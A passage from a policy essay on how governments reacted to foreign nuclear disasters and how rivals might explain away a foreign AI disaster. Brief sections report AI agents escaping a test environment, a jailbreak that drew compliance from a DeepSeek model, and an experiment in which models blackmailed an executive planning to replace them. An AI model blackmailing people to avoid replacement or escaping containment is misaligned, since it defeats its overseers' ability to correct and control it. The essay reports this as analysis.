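France was a democracy too, and it kept building reactors. It had 43 in 1985 and nearly 60 by 2000. Most of the additions were already under construction when Chernobyl exploded, but France also started work on two reactors at Civaux, in 1988 and 1991. It had cut back its orders before the accident because it was heading for a surplus of electricity.

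Opponents of nuclear power had fewer ways to stop it in France than in Italy. A single state company built and ran the French plants, the main parties of left and right supported them, and citizens could not force a national referendum. France also had little oil or gas and a shrinking coal industry, so no rich domestic competitor would have gained from a halt. French governments regarded nuclear technology, civilian and military, as a source of national independence. A government that attaches the same importance to frontier AI might resist a halt just as strongly, even if it is elected.

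The Soviet government had the most obvious reason to stop but at first carried on. It restarted the other three Chernobyl reactors by the end of 1987. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same design to correct the faults that had contributed to the accident. The government also finished two more reactors of that design, one in Lithuania in 1987 and one at Smolensk in 1990, but it abandoned the two unfinished units at Chernobyl.

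Resistance grew once Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made public protest possible. In the late 1980s, Soviet authorities cancelled several planned plants, including one in Crimea, after local campaigns. In August 1990, Ukraine's parliament, chosen that spring in the republic's first competitive elections, declared a moratorium on new reactors. It lifted the moratorium in 1993, when the country was independent and severely short of energy.

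Poland's communist government went on building the country's first nuclear plant, at Żarnowiec, for three years after Chernobyl, and the government that replaced it abandoned the project in 1990. The London Ukrainian Review's *The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe* concludes that the accident's main legacy in Poland was political rather than technological. The Philippines completed the plant whose construction Ferdinand Marcos had suspended after Three Mile Island, but never used it. The new government mothballed it in 1986, two months after Marcos fell. *When Power Becomes a Liability*, an essay on authoritarian politics and nuclear energy, calls Chernobyl "the final straw" for a project already notorious for corruption.

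These changes within individual countries are better evidence for the role of politics than the comparison between democracies and other countries, because each country's geography and plans for nuclear power stayed the same. They are still far from conclusive, because Poland was in an economic crisis and new governments often cancel their predecessors' favourite projects. But in all three countries, the decision to stop came after people outside the old leadership had gained some power over it.

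### Who could use a foreign AI disaster

If an AI disaster happened in China, many Americans would already be worried about AI. In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The share who thought it was too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

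They also have ways to act on it. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes labour groups pressing governments about lost jobs, environmental activists fighting data centres, and parents suing over chatbots that they believe contributed to their children's suicides. All of them could cite a Chinese disaster to support their current demands, as Dukakis cited Chernobyl.

But most Americans seem to want to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, and 12 percent thought the United States was. Among Republicans, 54 percent considered leading that important, the same share that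 said in the other poll that AI was moving too fast.

President Trump, too, puts American leadership first, but Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that two-thirds of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. Labow reports that 39 percent trust neither party to do a good job. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries surveyed.

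American opponents of AI lack two advantages that opponents of nuclear power had. The United States has no national referendum, so they would have to work through Congress, the courts, state ballots and local planning decisions. State and local decisions can stop a reactor more easily than a training run, which a company can move to a data centre in another state or abroad. Opponents also lack a wealthy industry that would profit if AI stopped. Fossil-fuel companies stood to profit if nuclear power stopped, but they sell energy to data centres. Labour unions more closely resemble the British miners, since their members' jobs are at stake, but they have far less money than the AI companies.

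If the disaster happened in the United States, public pressure on Beijing would probably be much weaker. In a KPMG survey that Wang cites, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54 percent of people in China and 17 percent in the United States said they embraced greater use of AI. In the Jamestown Foundation's 2024 *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities, 35 percent supported a six-month worldwide pause in AI development and 43 percent opposed it.

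These figures may overstate Chinese enthusiasm. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned to seize every new technology for fear of being left behind, and that most surveys cannot distinguish this fear from optimism. Wang thinks the calm results from "control, not consent". Censors remove criticism, and the government has dismantled the independent groups that might have organised it. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a planned national online ID system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors could also limit how much people heard about a foreign disaster, though state media would find an American one useful.

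Chinese experts have a better chance of being heard. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that favours a global halt, collects warnings from Chinese scientists and officials, including one that AI could eventually cause human extinction. Wang notes that Beijing can move quickly against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. If experts persuaded the leadership that frontier AI was too dangerous, it could order a halt without waiting for an election or a court. It could also cancel the halt just as quickly, and nobody in China could stop it.

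## How governments explain away a foreign disaster

A foreign disaster helps opponents of a technology only if people accept that it could have happened at home. Officials who want to keep the technology will try to show that it couldn't have, by blaming the foreign operators or the foreign design. John Downer calls this disowning the disaster.

In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) set out to explain why nuclear safety experts kept their credibility after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. An often-cited estimate had put the risk of a severe accident at one in 100,000 years for each reactor. At that rate, there was only about a one in seven chance of even one severe accident in the roughly 14,000 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by then, but at least five reactor cores had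 melted.

### Downer's four defences

Some defenders of the industry denied that the safety calculations had failed. Engineers design a plant to survive a stated set of hazards, known as its design basis. The tsunami was about 15 metres high and the backup generators stood 10 metres above the sea, so the plant had faced a wave it was not designed to withstand. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the outcome could count as a success, given the scale of the natural disaster. Downer replies that choosing the hazards is part of calculating the risk, so if the experts prepared for too small a wave, they got the risk wrong.

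Others argued that the plant was unrepresentative. The British columnist George Monbiot called it "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features", and the Japanese parliament's inquiry traced the accident to "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture". But General Electric had designed the reactors in the United States, where 23 plants still used the same type. Regulators had re-examined the design several times against newer standards and declared it safe. Before the accident, Japan was highly regarded for managing complex engineering.

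The operators and regulators had broken rules. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had hidden safety breaches for years, and a report for the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the accident was preventable and had revealed no previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. Downer accepts that misconduct contributed but doubts that it was unusual, because researchers who look closely at plants in other countries find broken rules there too. Even obedient staff have to improvise, because no rulebook covers every emergency. A risk calculation that assumes staff always follow the rules is therefore wrong, and the error matters most when the claimed risk is as low as one accident in 100,000 years.

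Governments' last defence is that experts have found and fixed the fault. The American regulator, for example, admitted that it had underestimated threats to emergency generators and began to revise its assessments. Downer agrees that such corrections make plants safer, but they address only the cause of the last accident, and nobody knows how many other causes the experts have missed.

Downer's argument rests on statements by officials, engineers and journalists, with no measure of how common these statements were or whether they changed anyone's mind. A government can also keep its reactors without disowning a disaster, if it accepts that some reactors will melt down and thinks the alternatives are worse. Downer also concedes that disowning doesn't always succeed, as in Germany and Japan. The analysis is more useful as a guide to what officials are likely to say than as proof that their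 words kept the reactors running.

### Soviet and Western accounts of each other's reactors

During the Cold War, each side said similar things about the other's accidents. According to Time's *Energy*, Soviet scientists insisted in the late 1970s that many safety devices considered essential in the West were unnecessary. Yuri Svintsev, who ran the nuclear safety laboratory at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, told Time that Soviet reactors had gone without thick concrete containment buildings because "the plants are so safe". However, the newest reactor then under construction was getting one.

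After Three Mile Island, the newspaper *Izvestia* quoted Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as saying that such an accident could happen only "in a capitalist country where they put profits ahead of safety", according to the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who co-wrote it, was lecturing in the Soviet Union that week. He told the Soviet scientists that none of them should believe Aleksandrov's claim, and predicted that the country would have a really bad nuclear accident within a decade if its sloppy attitude to safety didn't change.

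Aleksandrov, a leading promoter of the RBMK, the reactor type that later exploded at Chernobyl, was less confident in private. In *Chernobyl Notebook*, Grigoriy Medvedev (1989) recalls Aleksandrov telling Communist Party members at the power ministry, about a year before Chernobyl, that "God is still sparing us, comrades" and that they had not yet had an accident like the one in Pennsylvania. Medvedev, who worked at the ministry in 1979, remembers that details of the American accident appeared only in an internal information sheet. Staff lower down received fragments that fitted the official view that Soviet plants were completely safe. The public explanation therefore affected what the industry could learn, because it was also meant to reassure the people who ran the reactors.

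Officials expressed confidence in Soviet reactors until the Chernobyl accident. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the RBMK's design made a meltdown like the one in Pennsylvania "practically impossible". *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, a Soviet article published in February 1986, two months before Chernobyl exploded, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

Many Western officials in turn came to call Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident", according to Downer. Tom Marsham of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, who had visited a plant of the same type near Leningrad, thought its reactors had the potential for every sort of fault. In its interview with Zhores Medvedev, *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership* (1986), the *New Left Review* summed up the official Western reaction as "everything is entirely different over there".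 India's nuclear authorities later compared the risk of living beside an "intelligently-designed" reactor, meaning any type other than Chernobyl's RBMK, to that of driving 125 feet. The argument still has supporters. On the fortieth anniversary, the American magazine *Reason* published *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026).

*In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) points out that Western experts who blamed Soviet practices for Chernobyl were unconsciously repeating what Soviet commentators had said about Western safety culture after Three Mile Island.

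The Soviet government also tried to avoid responsibility for Chernobyl. Its chief delegate, Valery Legasov, told foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986 that his country had paid too little attention to how people and machines work together, and many listeners concluded that human error was the sole cause. According to Shlyakhter and Wilson's *Chernobyl*, he told the Soviet Academy of Sciences two months later that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth. The courts imprisoned the plant's director and five staff. Blaming the operators protected the country's other RBMK reactors, which the government wanted to keep running. Western experts put more of the blame on the reactor's design, which their own countries did not use.

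Schmid (2011), a historian of the Soviet nuclear industry, rejects the idea that Chernobyl was a disaster waiting to happen. Schmid argues that it happened despite continuing efforts to improve reactor design, operator training and communication between organisations. If so, a country making such efforts cannot take them as proof that it is safe.

### What British officials asked nuclear firms to do

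Governments seldom leave a record of how they decide to distance themselves from a disaster, but British officials did after Fukushima. The government released more than 80 of their emails under freedom of information law, and *Revealed* (Edwards, 2011) describes them.

On March 13, two days after the tsunami, an official at Britain's business department wrote to nuclear companies and their trade association. Britain was planning new nuclear plants, and the official feared that the accident could set the industry back around the world. The official asked the companies for comments that the department could use in ministers' briefings and government statements, so that everyone would be "working from the same material". Opponents of nuclear power were already comparing the accident with Chernobyl, and the official told the French company Areva that "we need to quash any stories" of that kind.

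The same official assured the companies that the reactor had been protected and that its safety systems were working as intended. Two more major explosions at the plant followed. A month later, the Japanese authorities gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's.

When the emails came out, a government source said that the official was junior, had no responsibility for nuclear policy and had not influenced ministers. The government had also asked its chief nuclear inspector for an evidence-based report. But more senior officials were also coordinating with the companies. The head of the government's nuclear development office asked the energy company EDF to welcome the coming safety review. In April the office invited companies to discuss a joint communications strategy to maintain public confidence in nuclear power. The safety regulator privately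 cleared the text of one announcement about Fukushima with industry representatives before publishing it.

The dates are the most useful part of this record because on March 13 nobody yet knew which faults had mattered at Fukushima, let alone whether British reactors shared them. The official had decided what the public should conclude before there was evidence for any conclusion. Britain was also not competing with Japan for the lead in reactors and wanted only to protect its own building programme. A rival government would want to protect its own AI programme too, and would also fear falling behind.

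### When the difference is real

Some disowning is correct. The RBMK had dangerous faults that most Western reactors did not share, and a Western government that shut down its own plants because of those faults would have been making a mistake. Three questions help to separate a justified distinction from one that is merely convenient:

1. Would the accident have been prevented, or been much smaller, if the stricken system had been like ours in this respect?
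2. Has somebody with no stake in the answer checked that our system really is different?
3. Could our system cause the same harm in another way?

A government with good answers to the first two questions can rule out a repeat of that particular accident, but it needs a good answer to the third before it can say that its own technology is safe.

Shlyakhter and Wilson list the faults behind Chernobyl, separating those in the reactor's design from those in its management and regulation. The table applies the first two questions to four of these faults.

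| Fault | Part in the accident | Did Western reactors differ? |
|---|---|---|
| The chain reaction sped up when cooling water boiled away | Fed the surge in power | Mostly, though Canada's reactors shared the tendency to a lesser degree |
| Control rods briefly added power as they went in | Probably made the surge worse | Yes |
| Operators could pull out almost all the rods | Left seven in the core, when the rules required at least 25 | Yes, staff could not take such steps on their own |
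| Managers did not tell operators about earlier accidents | Left them unaware of the danger | Only partly |

The first fault comes from the reactor's materials. A chain reaction needs something to slow its neutrons. In an RBMK, graphite does this, while the cooling water mainly absorbs neutrons, so the reaction speeds up when the water turns to steam. In most Western reactors, the water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens when the water is lost. Engineers could establish this difference from physics, without trusting anyone's account of Soviet society.

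The design of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, also counters the claim that the operators alone were to blame. The Sakharov Foundation describes a good reactor as one that tolerates its operators' errors, whereas the RBMK made those errors worse.

Management is a weaker distinction, because the American industry also failed to pass on safety warnings, even though Soviet secrecy was far worse. Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. In the United States, a relief valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio in 1977 and misled its operators. Nobody gave a clear warning to the staff at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where much the same thing happened 18 months later.

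Fukushima is the reason for asking the third question. Western experts also pointed out, correctly, that Chernobyl had no Western-style containment building. Three Mile Island had one, and it held in nearly all the radiation. The Fukushima reactors had containment too, and none of the four faults in the table caused their meltdowns, but they released so much radiation that whole towns had to be evacuated. The experts were right that a Western reactor would not explode as Chernobyl had, but it was wrong to conclude from this that a Western design could not contaminate a region.

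### What a rival could say about an AI disaster

No government has yet had to explain away a foreign AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but American and Chinese officials already describe each other's AI as less trustworthy than their own. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, had argued in Paris that February that openly released models give people a better chance of finding and fixing problems, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Officials could use these same arguments to explain away a disaster in the other country.

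The distinction between open and closed models is the easiest to draw, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the most capable American ones are not. It would be valid for some misuse disasters. If criminals had downloaded a model and stripped out its safeguards, a government whose developers kept their weights private could fairly say that criminals could not do the same with its own country's models, provided that nobody had stolen the weights. The distinction would be irrelevant if the model had caused the harm while its own developer was running it.

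An American official could blame the Chinese state, as *Reason* blames communism, and a Chinese official could revive Aleksandrov's line about profits. Neither description would be accurate, because private companies build most of the leading models in both countries. China does regulate its developers more tightly, and they must register many public chatbots with the authorities. But its main rules on generative AI exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public. Those rules would not have covered a model that escaped during internal testing, so they don't show that such an escape could happen only in America.

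A government that blames a foreign disaster on a careless company would often be partly right. A rival government could have blamed carelessness at OpenAI when the company's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026. This explanation is justified if the company ignored a precaution that inspectors have confirmed other developers reliably take, such as cutting a test system off from the internet. Without such an inspection, officials would only be assuming that their own companies are more careful. They would also have to explain why one careless company was able to cause a disaster, since every country with several developers probably has one that is less careful than the rest.

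The hardest claim to judge is that a country's own models were trained differently. Frontier developers in both countries train similar neural networks on vast amounts of text, much of it from the same public sources, and then use rewards to shape the models' behaviour. Their methods differ in the details, which they often keep secret. Reactor engineers could trace Chernobyl's power surge to the water and the control rods, but researchers often cannot say which part of a model's training produced a dangerous behaviour. A government that doesn't know which part was responsible cannot show that its own models were trained differently in the way that matters.

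After a foreign AI disaster, a government may say that its own country's models are safer. Tests published in 2025 suggest that whether this is true depends on the kind of failure. In the U.S. Commerce Department's evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A difference that large is probably real, even though the evaluators worked for a competing government, and it would matter if the disaster began with someone asking a chatbot for help with an attack.

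The models behaved much more alike when the danger came from their own choices. In June of the same year, Anthropic published an experiment in which models managed email at a fictional company and found messages showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. DeepSeek's R1 tried to blackmail him in 79 percent of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in 96 percent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and developers have since replaced all three models. Even so, neither American nor Chinese officials could have used these results to blame blackmail on the other country's models alone.

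An expert commission needs months to work out whether a reactor shares a foreign plant's fault, and it can't cause a meltdown to check. Testers can run a domestic AI model through a simulation of a foreign accident in days, if the affected country or the developer releases enough detail to recreate the situation. If the domestic model failed in the same way, its government would find it very hard to dismiss the accident as a foreign problem. But the government would have to order the test and disclose the result, and it might not. The Soviet power ministry kept the details of the Three Mile Island accident from the people who ran its own reactors.

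## Suspending, reviewing and resuming after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most governments that ran reactors checked their own plants for the same weaknesses, ordered repairs and continued with nuclear power. China did too, but it was the only major nuclear country to suspend approvals of new reactors during its checks, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012). Germany, Switzerland and Italy decided to do without nuclear power.

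The accident began when the March 11 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Its three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling. Diesel generators supplied power for about 40 minutes, until the tsunami knocked out almost all of them. Cooling systems driven by steam and batteries worked for several hours longer, and in some cases for more than a day, according to the American regulator, the NRC. When they failed, the fuel in all three reactors overheated and at least partly melted, and hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings.

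Foreign governments differed more in what they stopped than in what they repaired.

| Country | What it stopped | For how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Nothing | – | More backup power and cooling, better protection against floods and earthquakes |
| South Korea, Russia, India | Nothing | – | Similar upgrades |
| China | Approvals of new reactors | 19 months | Newer designs only, on coastal sites only |
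| Germany | Eight reactors in 2011, the other nine by 2023 | Permanently | A law closing every plant |
| Switzerland | Plans for new reactors | No end date | Existing reactors may run while they are safe |
| Italy | Plans to return to nuclear power | No end date | Little, since it had no running reactors |

### China's nineteen-month suspension

China had more reactor construction to interrupt than any other country. Before the accident it had 14 reactors, totaling less than 12 gigawatts, and was building 27 more, according to Zhou, a nuclear policy researcher. (A large reactor produces about one gigawatt.) The official goal was 40 gigawatts by 2020. Many people expected the government to raise it to 86 gigawatts, and the most optimistic reactor builders suggested 120, according to SHINE's *Cutback hits nuclear ambition*.

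On March 16, five days after the earthquake, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new plants until it had revised its safety standards. It also ordered inspections of existing plants. Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011) reports that the council declared all of China's running reactors safe in the same statement, before the inspections had taken place.

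Running reactors stayed on during the suspension, and builders continued work on the 25 or so units they had already started. But the government held back four approved reactors whose construction was due to start in 2011 and delayed a demonstration plant with a new gas-cooled design, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The government set four conditions for resuming. It had to inspect every nuclear facility, tighten the approval process, adopt a national safety plan and revise its long-term targets for nuclear power. Officials could meet all four with inspections and paperwork, without solving an open scientific problem.

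The inspections took more than nine months and covered 11 areas, including floods, earthquakes and power cuts. *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, by Li, Portner and Xu, describes an official report that found the running reactors "basically" in line with Chinese rules and international standards. But the inspectors also found that some plants fell short of new flood protection standards, that some needed better procedures for severe accidents, and that the country as a whole was poorly prepared to assess tsunamis, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*.

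The review was substantive. In February 2012 the State Council considered the inspection report and the safety plan, but surprised observers by approving neither and asking for changes. It gave preliminary approval that spring and lifted the suspension on October 24.

China resumed approvals under tighter rules, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. The government would approve only a "small number" of projects a year, whereas builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. New plants had to use "Generation III" designs, which had substantially better safety features than most reactors then running, and until 2015 they had to be on the coast. The design rule mattered a great deal because Chinese companies had been planning more than 50 reactors of an older type.

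Approvals resumed before the repairs were finished, because the government had required a safety plan to be adopted first but not carried out. The plan gave operators until the end of 2012 to waterproof cable openings and secure mobile generators and pumps, until the end of 2013 to reassess earthquake and tsunami risks, and until 2015 to calculate the odds of accidents caused by outside events.

In practice the pause lasted longer than 19 months. In early 2015 the energy data company Enerdata noted that no new project had received full approval. China's nuclear capacity still kept growing, as the figures below show. The 2026 figures come from *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026), a note by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

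| | Early 2011 | Early 2014 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running reactors | 14 | 20 | 60 |
| Capacity, in gigawatts | 11 | 17 | 59 |
| Reactors under construction | 27 | 28 | 36 |
| Goal or official forecast, in gigawatts | 40 by 2020, with 80 or more widely expected | 58 by 2020 | 110 by 2030 |

The new goal for 2020 was higher than the old official one but well below what the industry had expected. China still missed it, with only about 55 gigawatts even in 2024, judging by the EIA's figures. The accident therefore probably delayed China's nuclear growth by several years, although the suspension was only one cause. The switch to unfamiliar designs also slowed construction.

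China nevertheless kept its lead in reactor construction throughout the suspension. It has had more reactors under construction than any other country for 19 years in a row, according to Yicai's *China May Overtake US as World's Top Nuclear Power Operator by 2030*. World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026) reports that the State Council approved eight more on July 31, 2026.

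China's restriction on inland nuclear plants outlasted its official end date. At least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants before the accident, according to *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012). The government ruled out inland plants only until 2015, but companies had still not built any by 2026, and all eight reactors approved that July are in coastal provinces, according to *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (China Economic Review, 2026). The temporary restriction became a halt without any announcement. Inland plants were also the easiest to give up, because companies could build on the coast instead.

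Research also continued during the suspension. The Belfer Center describes Chinese companies racing to develop their own Generation III reactors while approvals were frozen. One company announced a design in November 2011, and a competitor presented another two months later. The two designs later became the basis of the Hualong One, which China chose for six of the eight reactors it approved in July 2026.

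China's suspension is the closest case in nuclear history to a strategic competitor pausing after a disaster abroad. It shows that a government with great ambitions for a technology can stop approvals within days, even when no serious harm has reached its own territory. But China gave up little by stopping, because no country was about to gain a decisive lead in reactors and the work it allowed to continue could keep its builders busy for years.

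### Reviews that let everything continue

Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, carried out the safety review that ministers had requested, a narrow technical exercise that did not consider whether Britain should use nuclear power. He found no fundamental weaknesses in British plants and no reason to curtail their operation, partly because an earthquake and tsunami like Japan's were far beyond anything Britain could expect. Weightman wrote in Physics World that the final report made 38 recommendations.

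*Fukushima 10 years on* (2021), an article by the British nuclear regulator, the ONR, reports that operators built a flood wall at the Dungeness B plant, stored enough fuel and water at each site to last at least 72 hours, and set up three regional depots of emergency equipment. By 2015 the regulator was satisfied that the industry had dealt with every finding of the reviews.

In the United States, six senior staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the country's rules. The National Academies' *Regulator and Industry Actions in the United States* quotes their conclusion that a similar sequence of events was unlikely there, so running and licensing reactors posed no "imminent risk" to the public. They also made 12 broad recommendations. In a written vote published in 2011, one NRC commissioner complained that colleagues had seized on the reassuring sentence and avoided discussing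 the staff report's "profound meaning for nuclear safety".

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, over the objection of its chairman, who first wanted a binding commitment to make the safety changes prompted by Fukushima. A month later, the commission issued three orders to existing plants. Operators had to provide extra pumps and generators for every reactor on a site and install better water gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. Plants with reactors like Fukushima's also needed reliable vents to relieve pressure. All the affected plants have since complied.

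France's nuclear safety authority, ASN (2012), was more willing to admit that a severe accident could happen at home, writing at the start of its opinion that an accident "can never be completely ruled out", whatever precautions people take. It did not ask for immediate shutdowns, but it made continued operation conditional on protecting the plants against more extreme events. Each plant had to have a "hard core" of equipment that would survive an exceptional flood or earthquake, including a generator and an emergency water supply for every reactor. The national electricity company, EDF, also had to create a rapid response force that could take over a stricken plant within 24 hours.

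Britain emphasised how different its situation was and France accepted that it faced the same kind of danger, but both kept their reactors running and improved their defences. Of the five premises behind a halt, France accepted the third, that its own systems could fail too, but rejected the fourth because it still judged continuing better than stopping. Persuading a government that its systems share a fault with another country's may therefore change its safety rules without making a halt more likely.

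The European Union reviewed all 132 of its running reactors in what it called "stress tests". Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators reported on the results, and teams made up mainly of experts from other member countries visited 23 sites. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) says that national regulators saw no technical reason to close any plant. But nearly all the plants needed improvements, which the Commission estimated would cost 10 to 25 billion euros in total. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety systems after losing all power or cooling, and ten reactors had no earthquake sensors on site.

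Governments had agreed on safety measures after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The most worrying finding of the stress tests was that in many cases operators had still not put these measures in place, 25 years after Chernobyl.

According to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*, the Commission had no power to order repairs, and some national regulators disliked how it had drawn its conclusions. The Commission also found that ten British plants lacked devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. A British government spokesperson replied that there was no evidence the plants were unsafe, according to AFP's *Nuclear safety upgrade needed 'nearly everywhere' in Europe* (2012). Most British reactors were cooled by gas, unlike Fukushima's water-cooled reactors, so the lack of these devices is less alarming than it sounds.

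Russia reassessed its plants by its own method and bought mobile generators and pumps. This was a more active response than the Soviet Union's to Three Mile Island. South Korea inspected all its reactors in spring 2011, listed 50 improvements and created a separate safety commission that October. India's reviewers recommended that reactors shut down automatically during earthquakes and have connections for pumping in water from outside. The government also promised a more independent regulator, but the bill to create one lapsed in 2014.

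### Why Germany left

Within a week of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered eight of Germany's oldest reactors to stop for three months. By July, parliament had passed laws that kept those eight closed and required the other nine to shut by the end of 2022.

Germany's change of mind was less sudden than it looks, because the country had already decided once to give up nuclear power. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013), in *Climate policies after Fukushima*, trace that decision to the anti-nuclear movement that led to the founding of the Green party around 1980. The Greens entered the national government in 1998, and a law of 2002 limited each reactor to about 32 years of operation. Merkel's coalition of conservative and liberal parties weakened that law in 2010 by giving the reactors another 8 to 14 years. In a poll for the environment ministry, 63 percent of Germans opposed the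 extension and 25 percent supported it.

The extension was only five months old when the accident happened, so Merkel's reversal mostly restored a policy that other parties had written and many voters still wanted. With elections approaching, conservative leaders also feared losing votes over nuclear power and, in the longer term, any chance of a coalition with the Greens. Meyer and Schoen (2015) argued that the reversal could spare the governing parties losses but could not win them extra votes. They still lost Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens won the leadership of a German state government for the first time after the March 27 election.

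Merkel asked one commission to check the safety of Germany's reactors and another to consider the ethics of nuclear power. The ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade because Germany had less risky alternatives. The exit did not depend on a finding that German reactors were unusually dangerous. The public had also come to expect a smaller role for nuclear power. In 1991, 60 percent of Germans thought it would be a major energy source in 30 years' time, but by 2004 only 26 percent did.

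The German nuclear industry was also in decline before the accident. In *Comparing electricity transitions*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues compare Germany with Japan, where electricity demand grew faster and governments worried more about imported energy. German nuclear power stagnated from the 1990s and competed with domestic coal and, later, wind and solar power. By 2011 it had fewer defenders than the Japanese industry did.

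### What became of the exits

Switzerland's cabinet decided in May 2011 not to replace the country's five reactors, which it expected to close by 2034. Voters rejected fixed closing dates in 2016 but approved a ban on new reactors in 2017. In Italy, a June 2011 referendum blocked a plan to start building nuclear plants again after the closures of the 1980s. Neither decision shut down a working reactor, so both were much easier than Germany's.

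Several governments have since changed course:

- Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a mistake, but operators have been dismantling the plants.
- The Swiss government proposed in 2024 to lift the ban on new reactors.
- Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 that would allow nuclear power again. In July 2026 World Nuclear News reported an initiative to strengthen the country's nuclear suppliers.
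- Belgium, which had also confirmed a phase-out after Fukushima, repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

Energy prices, dependence on Russian gas and climate targets drove these changes more than any discovery that reactors were safer than people had believed in 2011. A halt can therefore end even if the danger that prompted it remains. Germany's halt has been the most durable because rebuilding a nuclear industry takes much longer than repealing a law.

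Japan also planned to exit nuclear power but reversed course sooner. In September 2012 the government adopted a goal of running no reactors by the end of the 2030s. According to Aldrich's *Anti-Nuclear Sentiment and Japan's Energy Choices*, the party that won power that December was strongly committed to nuclear power. The first reactor to meet the new safety rules restarted in 2015. According to Fraser and Aldrich, protesters helped win new safety laws in Japan, South Korea and China, but only Taiwan's protesters secured an exit. Taiwan's last reactor closed in May 2025. A majority voted that August to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

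### Did democracies react more?

Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, reactor building slowed more in democracies than in other countries. The responses to Fukushima fit this pattern less well. Germany, Switzerland and Italy are democracies, but so are the United States, Britain, France, South Korea and India, which did not halt their nuclear programs. China, which is not a democracy, was the only major nuclear country to suspend approvals.

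A statistical comparison of 90 countries also found mixed links between national characteristics and changes to nuclear programmes after Fukushima. Countries with more open media and more stable politics were more likely to change their policies, but countries where citizens had a stronger voice in government and could better hold it to account were less likely to.

The result for the media supports the view that democracies react more, but the result for citizens' voice contradicts it. Countries with open media usually also give citizens a strong voice, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Most of the 90 countries had no reactors in 2011 and could change only their plans. The researchers also counted China among the countries whose approach the accident had not affected, which fits China's long-term goals but not its 19 months without approvals. Makarin and colleagues counted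 running reactors over several decades, so the two studies may have measured different things.

Open media do not seem to work by turning more people against nuclear power. In a separate comparison of opinion surveys from many countries, press freedom made no difference to how far support fell after Fukushima. Support fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those building new reactors.

Opposition that can win political allies may matter more than democracy. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, followed 12 established democracies for two years after the accident. They suggest that policy is more likely to change when protest is intense, the public agrees with the protesters and major political allies support them. They also suggest that protest grows more easily where a dispute and organised opponents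 already exist. These hypotheses come from the 12 cases and still need testing on others, but they describe Germany well. Britain was also a democracy, but its main environmental groups were concentrating on fossil fuels and both main parties steadily supported the government's nuclear plans.

### What brings a suspension to an end

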